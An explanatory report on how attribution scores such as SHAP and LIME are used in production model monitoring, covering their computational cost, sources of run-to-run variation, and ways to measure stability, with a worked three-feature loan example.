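# Reproducibility and Computational Cost of Explanations in Production Model Monitoring

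## Attribution scores and how monitoring uses them

Production model monitoring means watching a predictive model after a company starts using it. For example, a bank trains a model on past loans and then runs it on new applications. The new applications can come to differ from the old ones because applicants change, interest rates move, or another system starts sending a measurement in inches where the model expects feet. These problems rarely cause a crash, so the model keeps returning predictions that are less accurate.

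A monitoring system records a model's inputs and outputs and compares both with the training data. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes a commercial service that saves each request and response to disk, uploads them in the background and analyses them in hourly batches. If the true outcomes are available, the service also measures accuracy. But a lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower repaid, so companies look for signals that don't require outcomes, such as explanations of the predictions.

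Most of these explanations consist of attribution scores. An attribution score is a number that measures how much one input feature, such as an applicant's savings, moved one prediction away from a reference level. Many firms compute them. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey that 118 firms answered. Of the firms already using AI, 81% used some explanation method and 64% used SHAP, a family of methods and a software library that explain predictions with a formula from game theory.

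### What companies do with the scores

The simplest use is to give reasons for one decision. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. One company stressed the need to "show your work" when giving customers reasons for underwriting decisions, and another wanted explanations to answer complaints. A supplier to lenders converted the scores into percentages so customer support staff could tell people how much each feature had contributed to the decision. An applicant who is refused a loan gets a short list of reasons rather than the scores themselves, so the order of the features matters a good deal. US law requires lenders to state their main reasons for a denial.

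Companies also use scores to watch a model's behaviour over many decisions. They summarise each feature's scores over a large batch of cases, usually by averaging the absolute values, and compare the result with the same summary from an earlier period or from the training data. A change in the pattern of scores over time is called attribution drift. Nigenda and colleagues describe a simple case in which a feature that had little influence on the predictions gains a lot of it, or the reverse.

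Monitoring attribution scores can reveal data faults that a model's overall error hides. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict how long surgical procedures would take, using the first year of a hospital's records, and replayed the next three years as if the model were live. Two-thirds of the way through the data, they swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 to mimic a common data bug. The model's overall error did not reveal the problem, but the scores for the room 6 feature shifted clearly at the swap. Plotting the scores over time also exposed a real fault that nobody had noticed, a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's electronic records. These scores attributed the model's error rather than its prediction, so calculating them required the true durations. A lender using the same method would have to wait until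 it knew whether borrowers had repaid.

Drift in the inputs or the scores does not prove that a model has got worse. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) reports that Amazon's and Google's monitoring platforms both treat changing scores as a sign of possible trouble. It also cautions that a shift in an important feature does not always reduce performance, because the model may be robust to that shift.

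Auditors are the remaining audience. Data scientists at financial firms told Bhatt and colleagues that every deployed model had to pass an internal audit by risk and legal teams, with tests taken from rules such as SR 11-7, the American guidance on model risk then in force. The data scientists saw explanations as a way to check that a model behaves sensibly on particular cases. Auditors need a record they can examine later, and companies do not always keep one. The monitoring tool in AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* can save the scores of individual predictions, but does not do so by default.

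In 2019 these outward-facing uses were still mostly aspirations. Bhatt and colleagues found that the main users of explanations were engineers checking their own models, and that few organisations showed them to the people affected.

Errors in the scores affect each of these settings differently. A drift monitor averages scores over thousands of cases, which can cancel part of the random error. That averaging isn't available for a single applicant's explanation, or when an auditor reruns one stored case and gets different numbers.

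### Coalitions, background rows and the Shapley formula

An explainer (the program that computes attribution scores) measures how much a feature matters by comparing predictions with and without it. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the explainer substitutes values from elsewhere.

A coalition is a subset of features that keep the explained case's own values while the rest count as absent. The background dataset is the set of reference rows that supply values for the absent features. If the coalition contains only savings, the explainer keeps the applicant's savings, copies every other value from the first background row, and queries the model. It does the same with each remaining background row and averages the predictions. Each query is one model evaluation, the basic unit for measuring how much computation an explanation requires. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*,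 Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a background dataset of 100 rows as widely used in the official SHAP tutorials. At that size, one coalition requires 100 evaluations.

Write $v(S)$ for the average prediction when the features in coalition $S$ hold the applicant's values. With no features in the coalition, $v$ is simply the average prediction over the background rows, and this is the reference level. With all of them in, $v$ is the prediction itself. For a model with $d$ features, forming the set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

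$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the average prediction when feature $i$ joins coalition $S$. The fraction in front weights this change by the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when the applicant's features are revealed one at a time in random order. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's contribution to the prediction, averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed.

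*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives the main argument for this formula over others. It proves that, among all explanations that assign one number to each feature and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores must sum to the gap between the prediction and the reference level. A feature missing from the input must score zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall.

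This uniqueness holds only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be "absent". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say this is often the most consequential decision in the method. Filling in absent features from background rows can produce implausible applicants, such as someone with a very large loan and almost no income. The main alternative averages only over cases that resemble the applicant on the known features. This is harder to estimate, and in general the two approaches agree only if the features are independent of one another. Some users instead fill in every absent feature from a single reference row, as the example in AWS's documentation does with the column averages of a test dataset. Each coalition then needs only one evaluation, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the choice of that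 row as somewhat arbitrary.

### One loan application, worked in full

A hypothetical lender's model predicts the risk of default from three features, which are payment history, savings and loan size. For one applicant, the model predicts a risk of 0.80. The average prediction over the background rows is 0.20, so the three features' scores sum to 0.60. The explainer computes the average predicted risk for each of the eight coalitions of features.

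| Features set to the applicant's values | Average predicted risk |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 |
| Payment history | 0.30 |
| Savings | 0.36 |
| Loan size | 0.30 |
| Payment history and savings | 0.45 |
| Payment history and loan size | 0.50 |
| Savings and loan size | 0.55 |
| All three | 0.80 |

Three features can be added in six orders. If payment history comes first, the risk rises from 0.20 to 0.30, so payment history gets 0.10. If savings comes next, the risk rises to 0.45, so savings gets 0.15. Loan size then raises it to 0.80 and gets 0.35. The other five orders work the same way.

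| Order of revealing | Payment history | Savings | Loan size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment, savings, loan | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Payment, loan, savings | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Savings, payment, loan | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Savings, loan, payment | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Loan, payment, savings | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Loan, savings, payment | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.165** | **0.220** | **0.215** |

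The formula gives the same result without listing the orders. For savings, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, the two coalitions of one feature have weight 1/6 each, and the coalition of both other features has weight 1/3:

$$\phi_{\text{savings}} = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.16) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.15) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.25) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.30) = 0.220$$

The three scores sum to 0.60, as they must.

Savings is the leading feature, meaning the one with the largest absolute score, but it leads loan size by only 0.005. Loan size and payment history each raise the risk from 0.20 to 0.30 on their own, but loan size has a higher score because it adds 0.35 once the other two features are known. Averaging over orders captures such effects, but it also makes the calculation computationally intensive.

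### Why exact computation gets out of hand

Each feature is either in a coalition or out of it, so $d$ features give $2^d$ coalitions. Three features give eight, ten give 1,024, twenty give about a million, and thirty give about a billion. Each coalition needs one model evaluation per background row.

With 100 background rows, a model with ten features needs roughly 102,000 evaluations per applicant, which is tolerable. A model with twenty features needs about 105 million, which would take nearly three hours at 10,000 evaluations a second. Thirty features would take about four months. Many real models have even more features; the hospital model in Lundberg and colleagues' experiment had 2,185. Using the formula directly is impractical for models that large, so companies either estimate the scores or exploit the model's structure.

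### KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP and LIME

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works on any model by querying it on many coalitions of features. It then fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the model's output from which features were present. The regression coefficients are the scores. Lundberg and Lee chose the weights so that a regression over all coalitions returns the Shapley values, but in practice the program usually samples coalitions and returns an estimate.

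TreeSHAP is a family of algorithms for models built from decision trees. It uses the structure of the trees to compute exact Shapley values in polynomial rather than exponential time. Lundberg and colleagues report that it has no estimation variability and that, on moderately sized models, it runs several orders of magnitude faster than methods that treat the model as a black box.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, an older method. LIME makes randomly perturbed copies of the input, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a simple model, usually linear with only a few features, and reports that model's coefficients, which are not necessarily Shapley values.

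Tree models are common and well suited to this kind of monitoring. Gradient boosting, which combines many small trees, accounted for 32% of all reported AI use cases in the Bank of England's 2024 survey, far more than any other model type. The drift-monitoring study *FMMO* (2026) used TreeSHAP, an explainer for tree models, because its stability meant that a change in the explanations would point to drift rather than to the explainer.

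LIME's stability is more disputed. Ribeiro and colleagues called their method fairly robust to sampling noise. But the supplier to lenders that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed found that LIME's explanations conflicted with human intuition, and they cite later work tracing the method's fragility partly to random sampling. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) still raises "stability concerns" about LIME's use in finance.

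### Affordable estimates that vary

Any explainer that samples can return different scores when the same job runs again. In the loan example, a program that drew only two of the six orders could rank either savings or loan size first, depending on the draw. Hwang and colleagues show the same thing with the library that includes KernelSHAP. They took a neural network trained on real German loan records and ran the same explanation pipeline twice on one applicant, whom the network had rejected with high confidence. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the other ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

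More computation can make attribution scores more stable, but the amount needed rises quickly. Nigenda and colleagues measured less than 1% extra processor and memory use from recording a model's inputs and outputs. Explaining the predictions takes much more computation. In one of Hwang and colleagues' configurations, explaining 9,000 credit cases with ten features each took about 24 hours on a single NVIDIA L40S graphics processor. At 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows per case, that is around 920 million model evaluations. Ten times as many background rows would require ten times as many evaluations, and running the job five times to measure how much the scores vary would take five times the computation. A company without an exact method for its model can therefore compute estimates, but they vary, and making them more precise requires more model evaluations.

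## What it means for an explanation to be reproducible

Researchers use "reproducible", and related words such as "stable", "consistent" and "robust", for several different things, including whether two runs of an explanation job return the same scores. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations in *Unifying VXAI*. They found frameworks in which "stability" covers both sensitivity to small input changes and random differences between reruns. They also sorted the proposed measures into 41 groups, of which eighteen directly test whether an explanation matches the model and only two test whether it stays the same when the job runs again.

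Six properties need separating. They differ in what stays fixed during the comparison and what changes.

| Property | What stays fixed | What varies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical output on rerun | Model, input, method, settings, background rows, seed | Only the execution of the job |
| Small variation across seeds | Model, input, method, settings | The seed, and so the random draws |
| Robustness to small input changes | Model, method, settings | The input, slightly |
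| Agreement between methods | Model, input | The explanation method |
| Agreement between retrained models | Task, input, method | The trained model, at similar accuracy |
| Faithfulness | Model, input, explanation | The altered inputs used to check the scores against the model |

An explanation can have any one of these properties and lack most of the others.

### Reruns and seeds

A second run with the same model, input, settings, background rows and seed should return the same numbers. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) states the rule as "Identical inputs should have identical explanations". *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) makes it an axiom and argues that a method that gives identical cases different explanations cannot be accurate, because its output contains a random element.

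An explanation can be accurate enough for most purposes without being exactly reproducible. In the loan example, the exact scores were 0.165 for payment history, 0.220 for savings and 0.215 for loan size. A sampling program whose scores are always within 0.001 of these values will almost never produce exactly the same scores twice, but it will always rank savings first.

An explanation can also be reproducible but wrong. A seed is the number that starts a random generator, so reusing it repeats the same draws. Suppose the lender's program averages only two of the six orders, and its seed selects payment–savings–loan and savings–payment–loan. The program then reports 0.350 for loan size, 0.155 for savings and 0.095 for payment history. Loan size appears to matter far more than savings, although its exact score is slightly lower. Every rerun with that seed gives 0.350 again, with the same error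 of 0.135, so the repeated result is no evidence that the score is right.

Fixing the seed still lets an engineer regenerate a logged explanation. If the numbers differ, the cause must be something other than the seed, such as a changed model or software library. But a fixed seed also hides the variation between seeds from anyone who sees only the output. A lender could try several seeds and keep the list it preferred. An auditor therefore needs to know which seed the lender used and what other seeds would have produced.

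To measure how much an explanation varies across seeds, a company keeps the model, input and settings fixed, changes the seed and looks at the spread of the scores. Hwang and colleagues describe a single explanation as one realisation of a random variable. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) estimates the distribution of each feature's scores across runs and measures how much the distributions of different features overlap.

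The same spread in scores across seeds can be harmless or serious, depending on how far apart the exact scores are. Suppose the scores for savings and loan size each have a standard deviation of 0.02 across seeds, with independent and normally distributed errors. If the exact score for savings is 0.005 higher, loan size would still rank above savings in about 43% of runs. If it is 0.1 higher, the order would almost never change.

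Neither test can detect an explainer that ignores its input. A program that prints "savings, loan size, payment history" for every refused applicant would produce the same list on every rerun and with any seed, but the applicant would learn nothing about the decision from it. Dembinsky and colleagues give a similar example of an explanation that names the same concept for every input, which scores perfectly on consistency but is unlikely to be correct.

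### The background dataset is part of the question

Two explanations can also differ when neither contains an error. Suppose a model's predicted risk falls by 0.02 for each extra €1,000 of savings and rises by 0.01 for each extra €1,000 borrowed. For a model this simple, a feature's Shapley value is its effect per euro multiplied by the gap between the applicant's value and the background average. One applicant has €4,000 in savings and wants to borrow €20,000.

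| Background dataset | Average savings | Average loan | Score for savings | Score for loan size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All applicants | €6,000 | €12,000 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Approved applicants | €12,000 | €14,000 | 0.16 | 0.06 |

Both rows are exact, but they use different comparison groups. This person stands out mainly for the size of the loan when compared with all applicants, and mainly for low savings when compared with approved applicants. More computation would not make the rows agree. Sarpong and Commey conclude that scores have meaning only relative to choices such as the comparison group, and they ask researchers to report those choices with the scores.

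Whether a difference between two runs counts as an error depends on what the company meant to measure. Suppose each run draws 100 new background rows from the training data. If the company wants a comparison with the whole training population, the runs are estimates of the same scores, and their differences are sampling error. If it chose one specific set of 100 rows as its reference, a run with other rows measures something different, and the resulting differences are not sampling error.

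Hwang and colleagues show how a company could make its explanations more repeatable while unknowingly changing what they measure. A common shortcut uses K-means, a clustering algorithm, to replace the training data with a small number of representative points. This greatly reduced run-to-run variation in their tests. They then compared the results with explanations that used the full training data as background. With K-means, the top three features for a decision tree trained on a large credit dataset differed from that reference by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons. The figure was 6% with random samples of rows, which vary more from run to run.

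### Small changes to the input

An applicant with €4,010 in savings should usually get much the same explanation as one with €4,000. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure this with max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation within a small neighbourhood of the input:

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the original input, $y$ any input within distance $r$ of it, and $\Phi$ the list of scores. Interest in this property grew out of deliberate attacks. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) describes how an attacker looks for an input close to the original that gets the same predicted class but very different attribution scores.

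Repeatability is separate from robustness to small changes in the input. A decision tree might treat savings below €4,005 as a warning sign, so its prediction jumps at that threshold and the scores should jump with it. For two applicants just either side of the threshold, TreeSHAP would return exactly the same scores for each applicant on every rerun, yet the two explanations could look quite different. If an explainer samples, part of the difference between the explanations for two neighbouring inputs may come from new random draws. Using the same draws for both inputs removes much of that sampling difference.

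An explanation can also have low sensitivity and still be useless. Yeh and colleagues note that a constant explanation has the lowest possible sensitivity. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reliability index with the same weakness. The index is $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in an explanation under small disturbances, such as noise in the input. A constant explanation has $\Delta = 0$ under input noise, so it gets the maximum score of 1. The paper presents the index as a complement to faithfulness, not a replacement for it. Low sensitivity and faithfulness are compatible within limits. Yeh and colleagues showed that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can reduce its sensitivity and also improve its match with the model.

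### The disagreement problem

Different methods often explain the same prediction differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

Of the 25 interviewees, 21 treated different sets of top features as a disagreement between explanations, 19 looked for opposite signs, and 18 paid close attention to the order of the features. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Almost none compared the raw scores, and 24 said that scores from different methods aren't directly comparable because the methods compute different quantities.

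Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tabular, text and image data. They ran the sampling methods until more samples made little difference, or with far more samples than earlier work recommended, so random noise explains little of the disagreement they found. On a criminal-risk dataset with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for several cases. Disagreement tended to be stronger on German credit data, which has twenty features, and stronger still on text. However, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on images when both scored whole regions of the picture, with a rank correlation of about 0.90.

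Practitioners had no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, they described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models in a way that controls how much explainers disagree about them. But agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right. Dembinsky and colleagues relay a warning that methods can share the same biases, so checking one against another may only confirm a common mistake. Disagreement is also weak evidence of error, because the methods may be measuring different things.

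### Retrained models

Training usually involves randomness, so training twice on the same data can produce two models with similar accuracy that behave differently on individual cases. Hwang and colleagues treat this as a source of variation separate from the explainer. Suppose savings and payment history rise and fall together in a lender's data. One model may rely mostly on savings and the other mostly on payment history. An applicant with a good payment history but low savings should get different explanations from the two models, because the models treat that applicant differently.

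Some evaluation frameworks expect models trained on the same data to share explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this requirement, since models can make the same prediction for different reasons. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* describes a narrower requirement that is easier to defend. Under this rule, a method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs should give the same explanation for any two models that produce the same output for every possible input. Equal accuracy is a much weaker condition, because two models can each be right 90% of the time and be wrong about different people.

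When scores shift after scheduled retraining, the cause may be a real change in the model, even though the applicants are the same. A monitoring team can recognise such a shift only if it records which model version produced each explanation.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour on a particular input. Researchers test it in several ways. Yeh and colleagues' measure, infidelity, changes the input at random and compares the change in output that the scores predict with the change that actually occurs:

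$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\Bigl(I^{\top}\Phi(f,x)-\bigl[f(x)-f(x-I)\bigr]\Bigr)^{2}\right]$$

$I$ is the random change, and lower scores are better. The result depends on which changes the evaluator chooses. Yeh and colleagues prove that one choice makes Shapley values the best possible explanation, while other choices favour other well-known methods.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The loan example can show this with two explanations of the predicted risk of 0.80, "savings" and "loan size".

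The comprehensiveness test removes the named feature and measures how far the prediction falls. Replacing savings with background values lowers the risk by 0.30, to 0.50. Replacing loan size lowers it by 0.35, to 0.45, so "loan size" is the more faithful explanation by this test. The sufficiency test keeps only the named feature and measures how far the prediction falls short of the original. Savings alone gives a risk of 0.36, which is 0.44 short, and loan size alone gives 0.30, which is 0.50 short, so "savings" is more faithful by this test.

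The exact Shapley values put savings ahead by 0.005. Exact computation removes estimation error, but it doesn't show which test is appropriate or whether a Shapley value was the right thing to compute. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test has to depend on what the explanation is for, a point that becomes a legal dispute when the explanation is a notice of credit denial.

### Measuring the distance between two explanations

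Comparing runs requires a number for how far apart two explanations are. Hwang and colleagues use three main measures. Euclidean distance compares the scores themselves. For two lists of scores $\phi$ and $\phi'$ over $d$ features, it is

$$D(\phi,\phi')=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\phi_i-\phi'_i)^2}$$

Top-$k$ Jaccard distance ignores the scores and compares the sets of $k$ features with the largest absolute scores, $T_k$ and $T'_k$:

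$$J_k=1-\frac{|T_k\cap T'_k|}{|T_k\cup T'_k|}$$

Suppose one run's top three features are savings, loan size and payment history, and another's are savings, loan size and age. The lists share two features out of four distinct features in total, so the distance is $1-2/4=0.5$. With three features per list, the only possible values are 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Replacing a single feature moves the distance halfway to its maximum, so a moderate average can result from small changes in the lists.

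Jaccard distance also takes no account of order within the top $k$. Rank-biased overlap does, and it gives more weight to the top of the list. Let $A_\ell$ be the share of features that the first $\ell$ places of the two rankings have in common. Under the weights that Hwang and colleagues use, the distance is

$$R=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}\left(1-\frac{1}{d}\right)^{\ell-1}\bigl(1-A_\ell\bigr)$$

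The overlap is $1-R$, so identical rankings have a distance of zero. With the three features of the loan example, swapping the first- and second-ranked features gives a distance of 1/3, and swapping the second and third gives 1/9.

The choice of measure can determine whether a problem is visible. Suppose a run of the loan example returns 0.165 for payment history, 0.216 for savings and 0.219 for loan size. Its Euclidean distance from the exact scores is only 0.006, but the leading feature has changed from savings to loan size. Another run returns 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10. Its distance is about forty times larger, at 0.223, but savings is still the leading feature. Top-3 Jaccard distance is zero in both cases because there are only three features.

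Euclidean distance suits a user who cares about the size of the scores, such as an engineer checking an estimator's numerical error, but an applicant who receives an ordered list of reasons needs a measure of rank. Hwang and colleagues found that Euclidean distance made explanations look stable in many cases where the top features had changed.

### Does monitoring need stability?

The case for stability in monitoring rests on four premises:

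1. A monitor compares explanations from two periods and raises an alarm when they differ by more than a set amount.
2. A difference can come from the model and its data, or from the explainer's own random draws.
3. The size of the difference does not reveal which of these caused it.
4. An alarm is useful only if it usually signals a change in the model or its data.

The explainer's own variation must therefore be small compared with the changes the company wants to detect. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly warn that, without consistency, explanations can change for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour.

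The premises are hard to dispute, but they support a modest conclusion. They concern the quantity the monitor compares, usually an average, and don't require identical output. If sampling gives each case's score an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the error in the average over 10,000 cases has a standard deviation of only 0.0005. Averaging reduces the error less when one background sample serves the whole batch, because the cases then share part of their error. A company can also measure the explainer's variation by rerunning an unchanged batch and set its alarm above that level, though it will then miss any real change smaller than the noise.

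Some researchers object that the variation is worth keeping because it reflects uncertainty. *RoSHAP* (2026) criticises treating attribution scores as fixed when they are random, and ranks features by their strength and stability across repeated analyses. Hwang and colleagues likewise want companies to report the distribution of explanations over several runs. On this view, a company that fixes its seed and publishes one list overstates its certainty.

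The objection is right about the fixed seed, but it doesn't justify publishing a single run without one. Someone who sees a score of 0.350 for loan size can't tell that another seed, selecting the two orders that begin with loan size, would have given 0.100. The company can show this uncertainty only by repeating the job with different seeds and reporting how much the results vary.

Variation in an explanation across seeds mostly reflects limited computation, so sampling more coalitions will shrink it without making the model's prediction any more certain. *RoSHAP* instead repeats the analysis on resampled data, which captures uncertainty that more coalitions would not remove.

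A monitoring team that has measured how much scores vary across seeds can ignore any shift within that range. A lender explaining a refusal, however, has to give the applicant one list of reasons. If savings and loan size keep switching order across seeds, the lender must either compute the scores more precisely or adopt a rule for features that are nearly tied.

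## Why the same explanation job gives different answers

A lender can make its explanations steadier by using more computation, but this removes only some of the variation. Sampling more coalitions doesn't remove the differences that arise when the job uses a new background dataset every night. Neither a larger sample nor a fixed background removes the differences that arise when a software upgrade changes how the library calculates its scores.

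### Sampling the orders

The two orders drawn in the previous section, payment–savings–loan and savings–payment–loan, give loan size 0.35 and savings 0.155. A run that draws payment–loan–savings and loan–payment–savings reverses the ranking, giving savings 0.30 and loan size 0.15.

The two runs give different scores because they sample different feature orders, and loan size adds 0.10 to the predicted risk when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes last. Neither run contains a mistake. If each feature added the same amount in every order, the runs would give the same scores.

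The six orders also show how large the variation is. Savings' contribution minus loan size's is −0.20, 0.10, −0.19, −0.03, 0.20 and 0.15. The average is 0.005, which is the exact gap between the two scores, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 0.158. If the program draws $n$ orders independently, the variances add up to $n\sigma^2$ for the sum. Dividing the sum by $n$ to get the average $\bar D$ divides the variance by $n^2$:

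$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D)=\frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

The standard error is the typical size of the error in the estimated gap. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many orders. For the exact gap to be two standard errors wide, the program needs

$$n=\left(\frac{2\times 0.158}{0.005}\right)^2\approx 4{,}000$$

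| Orders sampled | Standard error of the gap | Approximate chance that loan size ranks above savings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.050 | 46% |
| 100 | 0.016 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 16% |
| 4,000 | 0.0025 | 2% |

If the gap were 0.05 and the spread the same, about 40 orders would be enough. The number of orders needed for a reliable ranking depends heavily on how close the scores are, which the lender doesn't know in advance. A model with three features doesn't require sampling 4,000 orders, because evaluating its eight coalitions gives the exact answer. But the square-root rule also applies to models with too many coalitions to list.

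### How KernelSHAP chooses its coalitions

KernelSHAP samples coalitions rather than orders. In its regression, a coalition with $s$ of the $d$ features present has the weight

$$\pi(s)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}$$

Coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full have the largest weights. With 15 features, a coalition of one feature has about 1,700 times the weight of a coalition of seven. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the scores to sum to the difference between the prediction and the reference level.

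*Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) describes how the program uses a limited budget of coalitions. Layer 1 contains the coalitions with exactly one feature present or exactly one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. Starting at layer 1, the program lists every coalition in a layer if the remaining budget covers the whole layer and the layer has enough weight to justify it. When a layer fails either condition, the program draws the rest of its coalitions at random from all the remaining layers.

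Their example has 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions. The last column shows their own variant, ST-SHAP.

| Layer | Coalitions in the layer | KernelSHAP | ST-SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | All 30 | All 30 |
| 2 | 210 | All 210 | All 210 |
| 3 | 910 | Random draws | All 910 |
| 4 | 2,730 | Random draws | 50 random draws |
| 5 to 7 | 28,886 | Random draws | None |

After two layers, KernelSHAP has 960 coalitions left in its budget, enough to list all 910 in layer 3. But layer 3 has only about 26% of the remaining weight, so drawing in proportion to weight would select from it about 250 times. That is far too few to cover the layer, so the program doesn't list it in full. Instead, it draws 960 times from the 32,526 coalitions in layers 3 to 7, and each run draws different ones.

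Kelodjou and colleagues measured the effect on a dataset of dried beans with 16 features. They ran KernelSHAP 20 times, each with a budget of 200 coalitions, which covers only layer 1 in full, and listed the four most important features from each run. They then divided the number of features that appeared in all 20 lists by the number that appeared in at least one. The result was 0.74, where 1 would mean identical lists. This is presumably an average over several cases, because in any single case where the lists differ, the ratio is at most 0.6 (three shared features out of five).

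They fix this by dropping the condition about weight. ST-SHAP fills the layers in order until the budget runs out and samples only within the first layer that doesn't fit. If the budget matches a whole number of layers, such as 30 or 240 coalitions in the 15-feature example, it makes no random draws. In their tests, the feature lists were then identical on every run.

To get this stability, the method always leaves out some coalitions. The version that needs the least computation uses only layer 1. It scores a feature by averaging its effect when it comes first and its effect when it comes last, then adds the same correction to every feature so that the scores add up to the correct total. For the three-feature loan example, this gives the exact scores because layer 1 contains every coalition except the empty and full ones. With more features, it leaves out every coalition that has at least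 two features and lacks at least two.

Kelodjou and colleagues compared the layer 1 scores with exact Shapley values on five datasets. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.64 to 1 and was lowest for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on credit card defaults. For that model, the layer 1 scores explained on average only 2% of the variation in the exact values, although that comparison covered just ten cases. A lender using this version would get the same list every time, but the list could match the Shapley values poorly.

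### A seed that does not control the draws

Fixing the seed doesn't always make KernelSHAP's random draws repeatable. Hwang and colleagues found in 2026 that the setting meant to seed the coalition draws had no effect when the program sampled coalitions instead of listing them all. They could fix the seed for the background rows, but some randomness inside the explainer remained, so they don't attribute all the variation they measured to the background.

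SHAP's documentation makes the problem easy to miss. The KernelSHAP page lists a seed "for reproducibility" among the settings, but KernelSHAP has no named argument for one. Engineers can still pass a seed without getting an error because the program has a catch-all for extra settings. The *Release notes* list no fix for this through version 0.52.0, from May 2026.

Testing the seed on a model with few features may not reveal the fault. By default, the program's budget is 2,048 coalitions plus two for each feature. A model with 11 features has 2,046 coalitions between the empty and the full one, so the program can list them all, and runs with the same background rows give identical scores whatever the seed. With 12 features there are 4,094 coalitions and a budget of 2,072, so the program draws coalitions at random. The test has to use the production model and budget, and it should start the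 program afresh for each run.

Hwang and colleagues' example of two contradictory explanations uses German loan records with 16 features, which give 65,536 coalitions, but the budget was 1,024. Under the layer rule, KernelSHAP would list the first 272 coalitions and draw the other 752 at random from the roughly 65,000 that remain.

### Drawing the background rows

Changing the background rows alters the scores even when coalition sampling adds no error. In the simple model from the previous section, whose features never interact, each €1,000 change in the average savings in the background rows moves the score for savings by 0.02. If savings have a standard deviation of €5,000 across applicants, the average of 100 random rows has a standard error of €500, which gives the score for savings a standard error of 0.01.

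With 1,600 rows the standard error falls to 0.0025, again by the square-root rule. But increasing the number of coalitions would not reduce it at all. If the two errors are independent, they combine as

$$\text{total error}=\sqrt{(\text{coalition error})^2+(\text{background error})^2}$$

Suppose a different model has a coalition error of 0.005 and a background error of 0.01, for a total of 0.0112. Sampling four times as many coalitions would quadruple the lender's computing cost and halve the coalition error, but the total would fall by only 8%, to 0.0103.

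One test by Hwang and colleagues helps separate the effect of background choice from that of coalition sampling. They used every training row as background, so the background could not vary between runs. On diabetes records with eight features, where the budget covered every coalition, the share of comparisons in which the top three features changed rounded to zero. On the German loan records, where KernelSHAP still had to sample coalitions, the top three features changed in roughly 9–13% of comparisons for two neural networks. The choice of background rows cannot explain those changes, so they probably come from coalition sampling.

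Exact methods also depend on the background data. The documentation for *kernelshap*, an R package, states that it returns exact scores by default for up to eight features, but these scores are exact only with respect to the selected background data. The same applies to TreeSHAP when it uses a background dataset. A job that draws new background rows every night can therefore return exact scores that differ from one night to the next.

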